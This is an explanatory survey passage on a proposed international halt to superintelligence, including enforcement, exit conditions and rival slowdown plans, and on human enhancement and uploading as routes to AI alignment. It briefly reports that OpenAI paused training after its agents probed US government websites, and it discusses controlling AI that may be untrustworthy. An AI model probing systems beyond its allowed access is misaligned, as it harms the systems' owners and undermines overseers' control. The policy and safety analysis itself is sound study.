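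Verifying that nobody is working on forbidden ideas is much harder than counting chips. MIRI hopes it can be done because few people are involved. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Inspectors would interview them, keep track of where they worked, and place auditors in some organisations. Informants and their families would be entitled to asylum. But the field outside these companies is much larger. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and a handful of them might be enough to develop a new approach that needed few chips.

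### What happens to a country that breaks the rules

A country accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the Council found against it, the country could face extra monitoring, the loss of its chips or economic sanctions. As a last resort, members could sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize the hardware or bomb the data centre, provided they published their reasons and stopped once the danger was over. Other members would agree in advance not to treat such an attack as an act of aggression.

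The same measures apply to countries that never joined. Scher and colleagues give two precedents from Iran. A computer worm reportedly built by the United States and Israel destroyed uranium centrifuges there in about 2010, and both countries bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. In a later post, MIRI argues that violence would seldom be necessary, because a country outside the coalition could not buy or make advanced chips, and the ones it had would wear out. The coalition could also ban imports of that country's AI services.

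North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, built a bomb and endured the sanctions. The world has survived a few countries breaking that treaty, but MIRI believes that a single superintelligence anywhere could kill everyone, so the draft treaty sets much stricter terms for leaving. A country must give a year's notice and, during that year, hand over or destroy its large chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment. Small countries might comply. If the United States or China refused, other countries could hardly bomb its data centres without risking nuclear war. The treaty therefore depends on both governments continuing to fear superintelligence more than they fear each other.

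### What the text provides for ending the halt

The agreement has no end date. The countries would hold a review conference every three years, and the Council could amend the text at any time if all its members agreed. It could also approve higher limits on the size of training runs. No article specifies what evidence would justify either change.

Scher and colleagues do suggest conditions in the discussion that accompanies the draft:

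- researchers have solved problems in AI alignment (making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend) successfully for years
- experts agree that their methods would work on a superintelligence
- strong controls exist against misuse and the spread of dangerous systems
- a single project, monitored by the whole world, carries out further development cautiously.

Governments might add others, such as a plan for dealing with mass unemployment or for preventing a few people from gaining too much power. An appendix describes two stages that follow the treaty. In the first, the world works on these problems, and in the second, it puts the solutions into practice and builds superintelligence.

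Because these conditions aren't binding, the halt would end only when the United States and China both agreed to end it. If the Council still had only two members, either could keep the halt in place indefinitely, an extreme case of the minority veto that Hanson feared in the Long Reflection. The two countries could also agree to lift it the day after signing, even if scientists or the other members objected.

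### Why monitoring cannot last forever

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argued for a halt in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, on the book's website, they say it can't, because researchers will probably find much more efficient ways to build AI if they have long enough, and somebody may eventually evade the ban.

Even well-meant research could undermine the halt. People might study existing models to understand and control them. Yudkowsky and Soares would welcome a complete understanding, but they expect that long before then, researchers will understand enough to build far more efficient systems and not enough to make them safe.

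The figures in the draft allow a rough estimate of how long the halt could last. If algorithms improved threefold each year, they would close the hundredfold gap between the banned level and the level that needs no approval in about four years. If the restrictions on research worked so well that a threefold gain took ten years, closing the gap would take about 42 years. But a single discovery could shorten the halt with little warning. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was worth about two years of ordinary progress.

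Scher and colleagues recognise that governments may one day have to compare the risk that a secret project builds superintelligence with the risk of ending the treaty and building it themselves. Governments might therefore have to end a failing halt before the conditions for ending it are met.

Yudkowsky and Soares wouldn't want monitoring to last forever even if it could. They suspect that a permanent ban would require draconian control over what people think and do, and they want humanity's descendants to explore the stars and become whatever they wish. Unlike H.F., they see the ban as a way to reach a different future safely. They would prefer to use the time to raise human intelligence through biotechnology, so that much more capable researchers can attempt the problem. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, published in May 2026, describes the result as "breathing room".

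### Whether a halt would hold back safety research

Some people who fear superintelligence as much as MIRI does think this time would be poorly used. They point out that safety researchers learn by experimenting on capable models and increasingly use them as assistants. A ban on more capable systems would deprive researchers of both the models they need to study and much of this help. If alignment turned out to be solvable within a few years, a halt might delay the solution by decades.

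These critics also doubt that the treaty would survive long enough for slow research to succeed. Some have simulated such agreements in war games and report that the agreements often broke down. They would rather advance carefully to the most capable AI that people can still control, and use it for as much safety research as possible while governments are cooperating.

Scher and colleagues reply that nobody should be confident in this plan. The first AGIs may not be able to solve the problem quickly. More capable ones would have a better chance, but building them creates the danger. Researchers would also have to trust the machines' work, or find a way to get honest work from machines they didn't trust. The draft treaty is designed to let governments maintain the halt for decades if they need to, but they could end it sooner.

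The draft lets the technical body authorise exceptions for safety evaluations, even above the limit of 10^24, and defenders of the treaty suggest that a team with a good reason for a large experiment could apply for the computation. This would allow individual experiments but wouldn't provide the steady supply of better models that the critics want. The two sides still disagree about whether an AI can be clever enough to do the hard parts of safety research while being weak enough for people to control. MIRI thinks it probably can't, while the critics think it plausible and say they would fall back on a longer halt and human enhancement if they were wrong.

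The critics also complain that MIRI has no good exit plan. Defenders answer that the Council can relax the rules once developers produce convincing safety cases, and that people who know more than we do should decide what counts as convincing. This is reasonable, since a test written now might be useless in twenty years. But it supports part of the criticism, because once the Council began to approve more capable systems one at a time, the treaty would become the careful advance that the critics proposed, with less safety research to guide it.

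### Slowing down is not the same as stopping

The best-known version of the critics' alternative is "Plan A", which former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and four others published in July 2026. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that they want to spread the development of superintelligence over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year.

Even this slower schedule would transform the world very quickly. In Rodriguez and Cox's interview with Kokotajlo for the 80,000 Hours podcast, economic growth under Plan A roughly doubles every year, and only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s. Under MIRI's treaty, people in the mid-2030s might still be using models from before the halt.

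Under a slowdown, developers keep building more capable systems at a pace somebody controls, while a prohibition makes them stop and requires somebody to decide whether they may ever start again. Both could begin with the same steps, because both require governments to know where AI chips are and to trust what they are told about them. A country could therefore support the early stages without having chosen between the two.

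### Other conditions for lifting a ban

The campaign group ControlAI proposes a fixed minimum period. Its report *A Narrow Path*, which its founder Andrea Miotti discussed in Future of Life Institute's *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, has three phases:

1. **Safety.** Countries pass laws and create institutions to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. Self-improving AI is one of the main targets.
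2. **Stability.** International institutions keep these controls from collapsing because of rivalry between governments or a rogue developer.
3. **Flourishing.** Scientists develop a proper science of intelligence, and use it to build AI that transforms the economy but stays under human control.

The 20 years are meant as time to complete the other two phases, so their passing wouldn't by itself make superintelligence safe. Ending the treaty also depends on scientific progress. Engineers can calculate the load a bridge will bear before they build it, but AI developers can't yet calculate what a new system will be able to do. If they learned to, regulators could limit abilities directly, as MIRI would also prefer, instead of guessing at them from the amount of computation. ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* asks supporters to start well before any treaty exists, without relying on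 diplomats, by drafting policies against superintelligence and then explaining them to everyone relevant in the democratic process.

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute released in October 2025, has a simpler test. Its signatories, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be built safely and controllably, and strong public support. MIRI's list doesn't require public support. If scientists proved that a superintelligence would be safe but most people still didn't want one, MIRI's conditions would allow the Council to end the ban, but the Statement's would not. The Statement doesn't specify how large a majority would count as strong support, or whether every country would need one.

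Ord, who proposed the Long Reflection, has a similar concern about consent. In July 2026 he told Wiblin that he prefers a moratorium to a pause, because people expect a pause to end by itself. If governments stopped AI development in 2027 and couldn't agree ten years later whether it had become safe, a ten-year pause would let the companies start again, whereas a moratorium would stay in force until society decided there was a compelling case for lifting it. A moratorium puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to resume development, which Ord thinks is right when a few people would be imposing an enormous risk on everyone else. He adds that the decision shouldn't belong to Silicon Valley, or even to the West. MIRI's agreement is a moratorium by his definition, although it leaves the decision to two governments.

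Ord hasn't settled exactly what a moratorium should forbid. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* lists several possibilities, including a ceiling on what systems can do, limits on using AI for AI research, and a limit on how much abilities may improve each year. The last would only slow progress, since even a low limit would eventually allow superintelligence.

He also sees that a moratorium could provoke a backlash. Companies might keep buying chips, or many developers might advance to just below the limit and race ahead as soon as it was lifted. This is the same danger of a sudden jump that Alexander described. But a long moratorium might become easier to keep as people got used to it and investors put their money elsewhere. If chips did pile up, governments could restrict the few companies that make chipmaking equipment. MIRI's draft also provides for limiting chip production, by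 allowing the Council to cap how many AI chips the world makes each year.

Ord thinks people give up on verification too quickly. When the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to reduce their fleets of nuclear bombers during the Cold War, somebody eventually thought of sawing the aircraft in half and leaving the pieces on the runway, where the other side's spy planes could see them. Ord suggests that the United States and China could similarly destroy equal amounts of computing capacity. This would prove that particular chips were gone, but not that no others were hidden, which is why MIRI also wants the register.

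### What governments and companies had done by late 2026

Scher and colleagues wrote that neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence in mid-2025 to agree to a halt. They instead described a gradual route in which the two governments would first make joint declarations and share some information, then open secure channels between senior officials and warn each other about large training runs. Binding limits would come only after that.

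By autumn 2026 the United States and China had taken a few of the early steps. After Xi Jinping visited the White House in September, the two governments announced regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence" dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that Donald Trump dislikes the term "AI" and uses "super intelligence" for the whole technology, so the name does not refer specifically to the kind of system MIRI wants to ban. China's announcement called the talks an AI dialogue. The next meeting was due by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

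On 10 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said that Trump and Xi would take the dialogue further in Shenzhen the following week, and that the countries would go on competing. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

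Companies had begun to talk about slowing down. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter was public by 30 July, when Holly Elmore of the campaign group PauseAI US and the writer Robert Wright discussed in the NonZero Newsletter whether its proposals were too modest. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry and cooperation between countries in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the pace needed controlling. Later that month, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after its agents probed American government websites, and that it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards.

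OpenAI's pause was a real halt, but it covered only one company, which had imposed it on itself and could end it at any time. Amodei's proposal would slow development without prohibiting anything. The agreement between the two governments doesn't restrict development. The next step on MIRI's route would be for each country to notify the other before a major training run, and neither had announced that it would.

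## Enhanced or uploaded humans as the way out

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people as intelligent as today's researchers can solve the alignment problem, even with the extra time that a halt on AI development would give them. They therefore want to use the halt to produce people who are more intelligent.

### The plan

In *Why would making humans smarter help?* (If Anyone Builds It), Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI researchers to alchemists, who wrongly thought they knew how to turn lead into gold. Later scientists also clung to favourite theories until experiments forced them to let go. Such mistakes usually do limited harm, but Yudkowsky and Soares believe a wrong theory about controlling a superintelligence would kill everyone, leaving nobody to correct it.

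They give Einstein as an example of a better way to work. He found general relativity by thinking hard about a few clues, long before satellite clocks made its effects obvious. People "one or two steps" beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann might learn to notice their own rationalisations and stop expecting bad ideas to succeed. Elsewhere on the If Anyone Builds It website, they imagine researchers who predict that a project will finish on time and within budget only when it will.

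The plan has four steps:

1. Governments shut down the development of advanced AI.
2. Biologists find ways to make people much more intelligent, perhaps with the help of narrow AI tools.
3. Many enhanced researchers work on alignment for years or decades.
4. They design a superintelligence that they understand, instead of training one and hoping that it behaves.

Yudkowsky and Soares say the halt has to come first, because even enhanced researchers probably couldn't solve the problem during a race between AI companies. They are also unsure the plan would work at all, but they call it the most promising option they know of and want people to explore others alongside it.

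Yudkowsky and Soares trust enhanced people more than AI because such people would have the same kind of brain and the same basic emotions as everyone else. Enhanced people would also need only enough intelligence to design a safe superintelligence, far less than a superintelligence would have. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that people may reasonably fear a power grab, but they expect this danger to be manageable if the enhanced researchers are visibly altruistic from the start, gain intelligence slowly, and work in an institution with good incentives. These conditions suit adult volunteers. If enhancement happens before birth, nobody can know whether the child will be altruistic, and the institution would have to choose its members after they had grown up.

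### The rival plans

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, sorted people's hopes for powerful AI into four groups in *Four visions of Transformative AI success* (2024). Most of the proposals for restricting AI fit his scheme.

| Vision | What it involves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Helper AIs | AI does what its human supervisors want | Aguirre's AI tools |
| Autonomous AIs | AI does what it thinks best | Uploads, which Byrnes puts in this group |
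| Supercharged human brains | Biological people become much more capable | Yudkowsky and Soares's plan |
| No transformative AI | Nobody builds it, either yet or ever | MIRI's treaty; H.F.'s permanent ban |

Byrnes points out that a delay is only part of a plan. If AI that transforms the world arrives in 17 years instead of 11, people still have to use the extra six years to prepare. One way they could use the time is to enhance humans. Byrnes doesn't object to this as a stepping stone, but he warns that the enhanced people may arrive too late, or be only a little more capable than today's researchers. He would therefore work on AI safety directly at the same time.

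He is more doubtful about a future in which enhanced humans remain the most intelligent beings. Neurons are slow and a skull can hold only so many, so he doesn't expect enhanced brains to come close to the best possible AI. People who wanted that future would need to keep the ban on AI indefinitely. Some hope to escape these limits by merging with machines. Sotala and Yampolskiy listed merging among the most promising medium-term responses to AGI, but Byrnes says he has never seen a plausible, detailed account of how it would work.

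### Whether more intelligent people would be more careful

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on human enhancement, expects it to reduce the danger from AI, but he has looked for arguments on both sides. His *HIA and X-risk part 1* (tsvibt, 2025), about human intelligence amplification (HIA), begins with Bostrom and Ord's reversal test. Few people think humanity would be safer if everyone were less intelligent. Anyone who agrees but opposes making people more intelligent seems to believe that the present level is the safest, which would be quite a coincidence.

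Benson-Tilsen also argues that extra intelligence helps careful people more than reckless ones. Someone who wants to build any kind of AGI can fail many times and learn from each failure. If an unsafe AGI would kill everyone, someone who wants to build a safe one gets a single attempt and has to rely much more on theory and foresight. He also thinks more intelligent AI developers would see more easily that their work was dangerous. And if many people clearly more able than today's developers warned against AGI, the developers would find it harder to dismiss the warning as ignorance.

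He then tried to argue against himself in *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026). Work on making AI more capable can absorb many talented people, because they can run experiments at the same time and combine their results. Alignment offers fewer useful experiments, and newcomers have to understand why earlier ideas failed before they can contribute. It may also depend more on patience, humility and judgement, which IQ tests don't measure well. Passing new laws depends on persuading voters and officials, most of whom would not be enhanced.

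Suppose that, at the present pace, alignment needs another 60 years and AGI needs 30. If enhancement doubles the speed of both, alignment takes 30 years and AGI takes 15, so AGI still comes first, and 15 years sooner. An effective halt removes this problem because only alignment research can then speed up. But inspectors would struggle to find theorists who were looking for new kinds of AI, and Benson-Tilsen expects such theoretical work to attract very intelligent people and to benefit from their help more than most research does. Enhancement could therefore make the halt harder to enforce.

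Greater intelligence could also make people more confident without improving their judgement. Benson-Tilsen compares this to a three-year-old who suddenly gains an adult's strength but not the self-control. People who had always been cleverer than those around them might stop listening to advice. If they formed a close community, they might all make the same mistake, and everyone else might trust them too much to notice.

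People who are already very intelligent provide some evidence of how enhanced humans might behave. A commenter estimated that about 11 million people have an IQ above 145 and that almost none of them work on the risks of AI. Another reader replied that the estimate was too high because it applied the average IQ of rich, healthy countries to the whole world, and the commenter's later estimates ranged from one million to 7.5 million. Even one million would be enough to show that high intelligence alone doesn't lead people to work on this danger. Many of the people building advanced AI are also extremely intelligent, and many of them disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares about the risk. The plan relies on people more capable than almost any of these. They might behave differently, but nobody has been able to observe them.

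The premise is therefore stronger as a claim about solving problems than about caution or good values. The plan would depend heavily on the institution that chose the researchers and checked their work. Benson-Tilsen assumes enhancement would be open to everyone, because he thinks restricting it would be unfair and probably impossible. The institution could not stop enhanced people it had not chosen from joining AI companies.

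### How much embryo selection can add

The simplest way to have more intelligent children would be to choose among embryos created by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which a clinic fertilises several eggs outside the body. The clinic can read each embryo's DNA and calculate a polygenic score, which predicts a trait by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. The parents then choose which embryo to implant.

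The expected gain over picking an embryo at random is

gain = i(n) × r × s

- **i(n)** is the expected value of the highest of n random draws from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For ten embryos it is about 1.54.
- **r** is the correlation between the score and the genetic part of the trait. A perfect predictor has an r of 1 and a useless one has an r of 0.
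- **s** is the standard deviation of that genetic part among siblings, which measures how widely they usually differ.

Shulman and Bostrom used 7.5 IQ points for s, according to *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about their work. That is half the standard deviation of 15 in the whole population. With ten embryos and a perfect predictor, the expected gain is 1.54 × 1 × 7.5, or about 11.5 points, which matches their simulation of ten million couples. If r is 0.4, the gain falls to about 4.6 points.

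| Embryos | Gain with a perfect predictor | Gain with r = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 points | 1.7 points |
| 5 | 8.7 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 11.5 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 18.8 | 7.5 |
| 1,000 | 24.3 | 9.7 |

Selecting from 1,000 embryos instead of ten only about doubles the gain, because each additional embryo is less likely to beat the best one so far. Improving the genetic predictor helps more than adding embryos. In practice, even ten healthy embryos is optimistic, according to *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* in the genetics newsletter The Infinitesimal.

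Other published estimates are very different, mostly because they rest on different assumptions about the predictor. Suppose a score accounts for a share v of the variance in IQ. The genetic variance among siblings is about half that of the population, so the predicted part of their IQ has a standard deviation of 15 × √(v/2), which replaces r × s in the formula.

| Share of variation the score accounts for | Basis | Gain from the best of ten |
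|---|---|---|
| 50% | Shulman and Bostrom's perfect predictor | 11.5 points |
| 33% | Upper limit for common variants, as estimated by Gwern, in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* | 9.4 |
| 14% | The Infinitesimal's limit, from studies of siblings | 6.1 |
| 4.9% | A score published in 2022, tested within families | 3.6 |

An r of 0.4 corresponds to 8% in this table, so the 4.6-point estimate assumes a better predictor than the one from 2022. Studies of siblings give lower figures because a score can pick up differences between families, such as wealth, that don't distinguish one embryo from another. The Infinitesimal adds that a person's IQ score changes by an average of about eight points on a retest a month later, which is more than the six points it expects from an ideal score. (A gain in the average still matters across many children, even if nobody could detect it in one.)

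Geneticists also don't fully understand what the scores measure. Some family studies have found that variants linked to higher intelligence in people who carry them tend to be linked to lower intelligence in people whose parents carried them but didn't pass them on. Hidden errors in the data may explain this, in which case the scores could be distorted in unknown ways.

If every child gained 4.6 IQ points and nothing else changed, about 2.6 times as many people would have an IQ above 145. With a gain of 11.5 points, about nine times as many would. Embryo selection could therefore eventually produce many more gifted researchers, but it would barely raise the ability of the most gifted, and Yudkowsky and Soares want people smarter than Einstein and von Neumann. In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Shulman and Bostrom concluded that embryo selection alone would probably have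 significant but not drastic effects over 50 years, though larger effects could build up over several generations.

### Repeated selection and stronger methods

Shulman and Bostrom also described iterated embryo selection, which would fit several generations into a few years. Biologists would choose the best embryos, take stem cells from them, turn those cells into eggs and sperm, and combine these to make new embryos. They could then repeat the process. Each round might take six months or less, and no child would be born until after the last round.

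Five rounds of choosing the best of ten would add about 58 points with a perfect predictor, or 23 with r = 0.4, if each round worked as well as the first. The real gain would be smaller, because selection reduces the variation it depends on. The process could also cause inbreeding unless it began with many donors, but then the child would be less closely related to the parents who raised it, which Shulman and Bostrom thought could put parents off.

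In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen aims much higher, for many people to be seven standard deviations, or 105 IQ points, above average. Only about one person in a trillion would score that high by chance. He thinks changes to eggs, sperm or embryos are the most likely way to get there. Biologists might edit many variants in a stem cell, pick the best chromosomes from several cells, or repeatedly trigger in a dish the natural shuffling of genes and keep the best results.

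He calculates that methods like these could raise an embryo's polygenic score by ten standard deviations. The scores he relies on account for a little over 12% of the variation in IQ, so their correlation with IQ is at least one third. Ten standard deviations of score would therefore add about 3.3 standard deviations of IQ, or 50 points. Within families, the scores account for only 4.9% of the variation, which gives a correlation of about 0.22 and a gain of 33 points. Both calculations assume that the effects keep adding up far beyond the measured range. Even 50 points is less than half of Benson-Tilsen's target, though the children of exceptional parents would start from a higher baseline.

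The main technical barrier is epigenetic. Chemical marks on DNA help control which genes are active, and the body resets many of these marks as it makes eggs and sperm. Biologists don't yet know how to give a heavily altered human cell the right marks to grow into a healthy baby.

Methods for adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up, but Benson-Tilsen sees serious problems with all of them:

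- **Gene editing in the brain:** Editing tools are hard to deliver to enough brain cells and can damage DNA. Many of the relevant genes also do their work in childhood. He gives an optimistic limit of two or three standard deviations.
- **Brain implants:** He thinks a large effect would take more than a million connections, but current implants provide fewer than 10,000, and their electrodes kill more neurons than they record.
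- **Extra neurons:** Surgeons could transplant cells grown in a laboratory, but nobody knows how to make neurons of high enough quality or get them to work properly with the rest of the brain.
- **Signalling molecules:** A drug might restore some of a child's ability to learn, but it could also disrupt what the adult brain has already learned.

Methods for enhancing adults might not be quicker to develop. Geneticists can compare the DNA of large numbers of living people with their test results, but there is no similar data for brain implants or transplants. Benson-Tilsen argues in a 2026 *FAQ* that each experiment could take months or years, and that after a successful one the patient might need years more to learn new ways of thinking.

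### What biologists and clinics could do by 2026

American companies were already selling polygenic scores for embryos, mostly to reduce the risk of disease, though some also offered predictions of intelligence. Parents don't necessarily use these scores as the formula assumes. *How Much Can Embryo Selection Increase IQ?*, by the philosopher Jonathan Anomaly and the psychologist Russell Warne, discusses why most parents don't simply choose the embryo with the highest predicted IQ. A family that also considers disease risk will gain fewer IQ points on average.

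The first children whose parents had used polygenic screening were about six years old in 2026, so nobody could yet check whether the screening had produced more capable adults.

Embryo editing was further behind. By late 2025 the American start-ups Preventive and Manhattan Genomics had announced plans to research it as a way to prevent inherited disease. But Congress had repeatedly barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. No laboratory had shown that it could safely edit the hundreds of variants needed for a large change in intelligence. Iterated selection was also out of reach. In September 2025 a team at Oregon Health & Science University reported making human eggs from skin cells and fertilising them, but the resulting embryos had abnormal chromosomes.

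Funding was also scarce. *SFF's HSEE grant round* (2026) announced that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic funder, planned to give $2–4 million that year to projects on human enhancement and empowerment. One estimate in the discussion of *HIA and X-risk part 2* put the cost of developing strong genetic enhancement within five or ten years at $200 million to $1 billion, so the fund's whole round would cover at most 2% of it.

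### The decades until the children are adults

A reader of *New cause area*, an essay in favour of enhancement, pointed out that a baby conceived today could not work as a researcher for at least 20 to 25 years. If biologists first need five to ten years to develop the methods, the first enhanced researchers would start work 25 to 35 years from now. They would then need years or decades to solve alignment.

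They would have between seven and 17 years if MIRI's halt lasted about 42 years, which is the estimate of how long very effective limits on AI research might preserve it. A cautious society might also want to see one lightly enhanced generation grow up healthy before trying stronger enhancements. That would delay the plan by another 20 years or more, probably past the end of the halt.

Benson-Tilsen agrees that genetic enhancement is almost useless if AGI arrives within 15 years, but he argues that nobody should be confident it will. In his view, current AI systems got most of their abilities by copying what people had written, and they still lag far behind people at learning from a few examples and forming new concepts. Anthropic's estimate that Claude leads a quarter of its AI research is some evidence against him, although a system can be good at improving existing methods and still be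 unable to invent the new ones that AGI might need.

He also argues that speeding up enhancement is worthwhile even if AGI will probably come first. Suppose AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each year. The chance that it hasn't arrived after 40 years is 0.95^40, or about 13%, and after 50 years about 8%. If enhanced researchers make the world safe in year 40 instead of year 50, the risk falls by about five percentage points. With a 10% chance each year, it falls by about one point.

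On these figures, the plan also depends heavily on the halt. If a treaty cut the yearly chance from 5% to 1%, the chance of reaching year 40 without AGI would rise from 13% to 67%. Getting enhancement ten years early would help much less. A commenter on *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* had spent several years researching enhancement before moving to AI alignment. The commenter thought genetic engineering could achieve a lot over several generations, but that there wasn't time for even one.

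### Uploading as the other exit

Uploads could do the same job without first having to grow up. Engineers could upload an experienced alignment researcher and run as many fast copies as their computers allowed.

An upload might be safer than an AI because it would be copied from a person whose character was already known. Byrnes considers copying unusually decent people the most straightforward way to give a machine human values. He argues that if such people can make good decisions about the future, accurate copies of them can too, and that if no human can, humanity is in trouble whatever it builds. This argument requires the copies to stay accurate, and people who had always behaved well with ordinary power might not do so as a thousand fast copies.

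Scientists were still very far from copying a person in 2026. They had mapped the wiring of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, in 1986, but decades later still could not fully reproduce its behaviour on a computer. In October 2024 the FlyWire project published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and more than 50 million connections. Philip Shiu and colleagues used it to build a simple simulation, which correctly predicted several of the neurons involved in feeding and grooming. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain, along with recordings of activity in many of its neurons.

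A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 600,000 times as many as a fly's, and its volume is more than a million times that of the mouse sample. A wiring diagram also leaves out much of what an upload would need. Benson-Tilsen notes that scientists partly understand what happens in a neuron in under a second, but know little about the slower changes that learning and thinking depend on. Nobody had emulated the brain of a particular mouse or person.

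Benson-Tilsen opposes uploading mainly because it is dangerous. Like Bostrom, he fears that partial success would lead to brain-like AI. Because an emulation isn't confined to a skull, engineers could keep adding hardware to it. They would also probably get its values wrong. Much of what people care about depends on structures deep in the brain, which vary more in form than the outer layer and would take more work to model. Engineers who couldn't measure some detail would try different settings until the emulation worked, and could end up with a capable mind that no longer cared about the same things as the original person.

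Byrnes classes uploads as autonomous AIs for related reasons, since people could modify them in ways that are impossible with a biological brain. He thinks uploads are very unlikely to arrive before AGI but could be useful if they did. A commenter preferred to group uploads with enhanced humans, because an accurate copy deserves as much trust as the original person, which "isn't necessarily all that much".

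A strict ban on AGI, molecular nanotechnology and uploading would block this way out. Even a ban on nanotechnology alone might block it if, as Eth believes, brain scanning requires probes small enough to work inside living cells. Biological enhancement would remain legal unless lawmakers followed H.F. and banned it too. Enhanced researchers could then study alignment, but they couldn't use any solution they found until the AGI ban was lifted.

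### Whether parents may design a child

The philosopher Jürgen Habermas objected to genetic enhancement in *The Future of Human Nature* (2003), arguing that people who learned that their parents had designed them might no longer see their lives as their own. A grown child can challenge and reject an upbringing, but not a genetic choice. Habermas also thought that designing someone creates a permanent inequality between the designer and the person designed. He made an exception for preventing serious disease, because one can assume the child would agree.

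The replies to McKibben apply here too, and defenders add that greater intelligence gives people more options in life. A child born through embryo selection also can't complain that her parents changed her, because if they had picked another embryo, a different person would have been born. This reply is weaker for editing, which changes an embryo that might have developed anyway.

Yudkowsky and Soares's plan makes Habermas's objection more pressing, because it would encourage people to have children partly in the hope that the children would save the world. An enhanced child might prefer to write music, and a fair version of the plan would have to let her and rely on enough others choosing to become alignment researchers. Benson-Tilsen counts it as a drawback that the child can't consent. He adds that parents could also choose genes for good physical and mental health.

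Michael Sandel, another philosopher, was more concerned about parents and society. In *The Case against Perfection* (2007) he argued that people should appreciate children as gifts and not treat them as products of their parents' will. He feared that a drive for mastery would make parents less willing to accept the child they get. It might also weaken solidarity, since people who saw talent as an achievement rather than luck would feel less obliged to share its rewards with the less fortunate.

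Parents already vaccinate their children and send them to school without loving them any less, so control over a child's future isn't always harmful. Sandel allowed for medicine and education, but it is hard to say where they end and mastery begins. His point about solidarity would be most serious if only rich people could afford enhancement. Wide access would help, though it would also give the technology to people who wanted to build AGI.

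Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that the plan raises ethical problems, but weigh these against extinction. This reply is strong if AI is as dangerous as they think and enhancement has a reasonable chance of helping. Someone who doubts either claim has much less reason to set aside Habermas's and Sandel's objections.

### Whether the upload is the same person

Nicholas Agar argued in *Humanity's End* (2010) that uploading is a bad bet for the person who does it. If a computer program can't be conscious, someone who lets a machine destroy their brain to make an upload dies. Agar thought that people who could stay healthy by biological means would gain too little from uploading to justify even a small chance of dying this way. His argument is weaker for someone who is about to die anyway, and weaker still for someone who has agreed to be scanned after death.

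In *Artificial You* (2019), Susan Schneider raised a problem that would remain even if uploads were conscious. If a scanner left the original brain unharmed, the woman who walked out of the laboratory and the upload in the computer couldn't be the same individual, since they would go on to have separate lives. The upload therefore seems to be a copy. Destroying the original brain during the scan would leave only the upload, but it's hard to see how this could turn a copy into the original.

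Some philosophers reply that a person may survive if machines replace the brain one neuron at a time, so that its activity never stops. Others, following Derek Parfit, think what matters is that a person's memories and character continue, even if the result isn't strictly the same person. These replies may comfort a volunteer, but they don't prove that Agar or Schneider is wrong.

Whether an upload is the same person as the original matters less for uploading as a way out than it does for the volunteer. A copy that reasons and cares as the original did could work on alignment even if the original had died. But if people uploaded in large numbers to escape death and Agar was right, many might die without anyone noticing, because their copies would insist that they had survived.

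### Suffering in emulated minds

If uploads are conscious, they can suffer. In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), the philosopher of mind Thomas Metzinger called for a global moratorium until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. He argued that nobody yet has a good theory of consciousness or suffering, and that software can be copied very quickly, so a single mistake could cause an enormous amount of suffering. He wanted scientists to study the problem in the meantime, and he allowed for the date to change as they learned more.

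Uploading is an especially clear case, because its purpose is to reproduce a mind that is already conscious. The first emulations would probably contain errors. An emulation might be confused or in pain, and unable to tell anyone if the parts that control speech didn't work. Engineers could practise on mice first, but a badly emulated mouse might suffer too. Byrnes also worries that large computers could run vast numbers of conscious minds in terrible conditions. He expects powerful AI to be conscious whether or not it copies a brain, so he would not expect a ban on uploads alone to prevent this.

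Supporters of uploading could answer that careful rules would reduce the danger. A laboratory might have to test small parts of a brain before running a whole one, pause an emulation at the first sign of distress, and get permission for each copy. But these rules would protect uploads only where somebody enforced them, and a thief could steal an upload's file and run it in secret.

Metzinger's moratorium would rule out uploading as a way to solve alignment before 2050, unless scientists learned enough to end it sooner. It would not restrict biological enhancement, which creates no artificial minds. But a genetically enhanced child conceived in 2030 would be only 20 in 2050.

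## Bostrom's calculation of how long to wait

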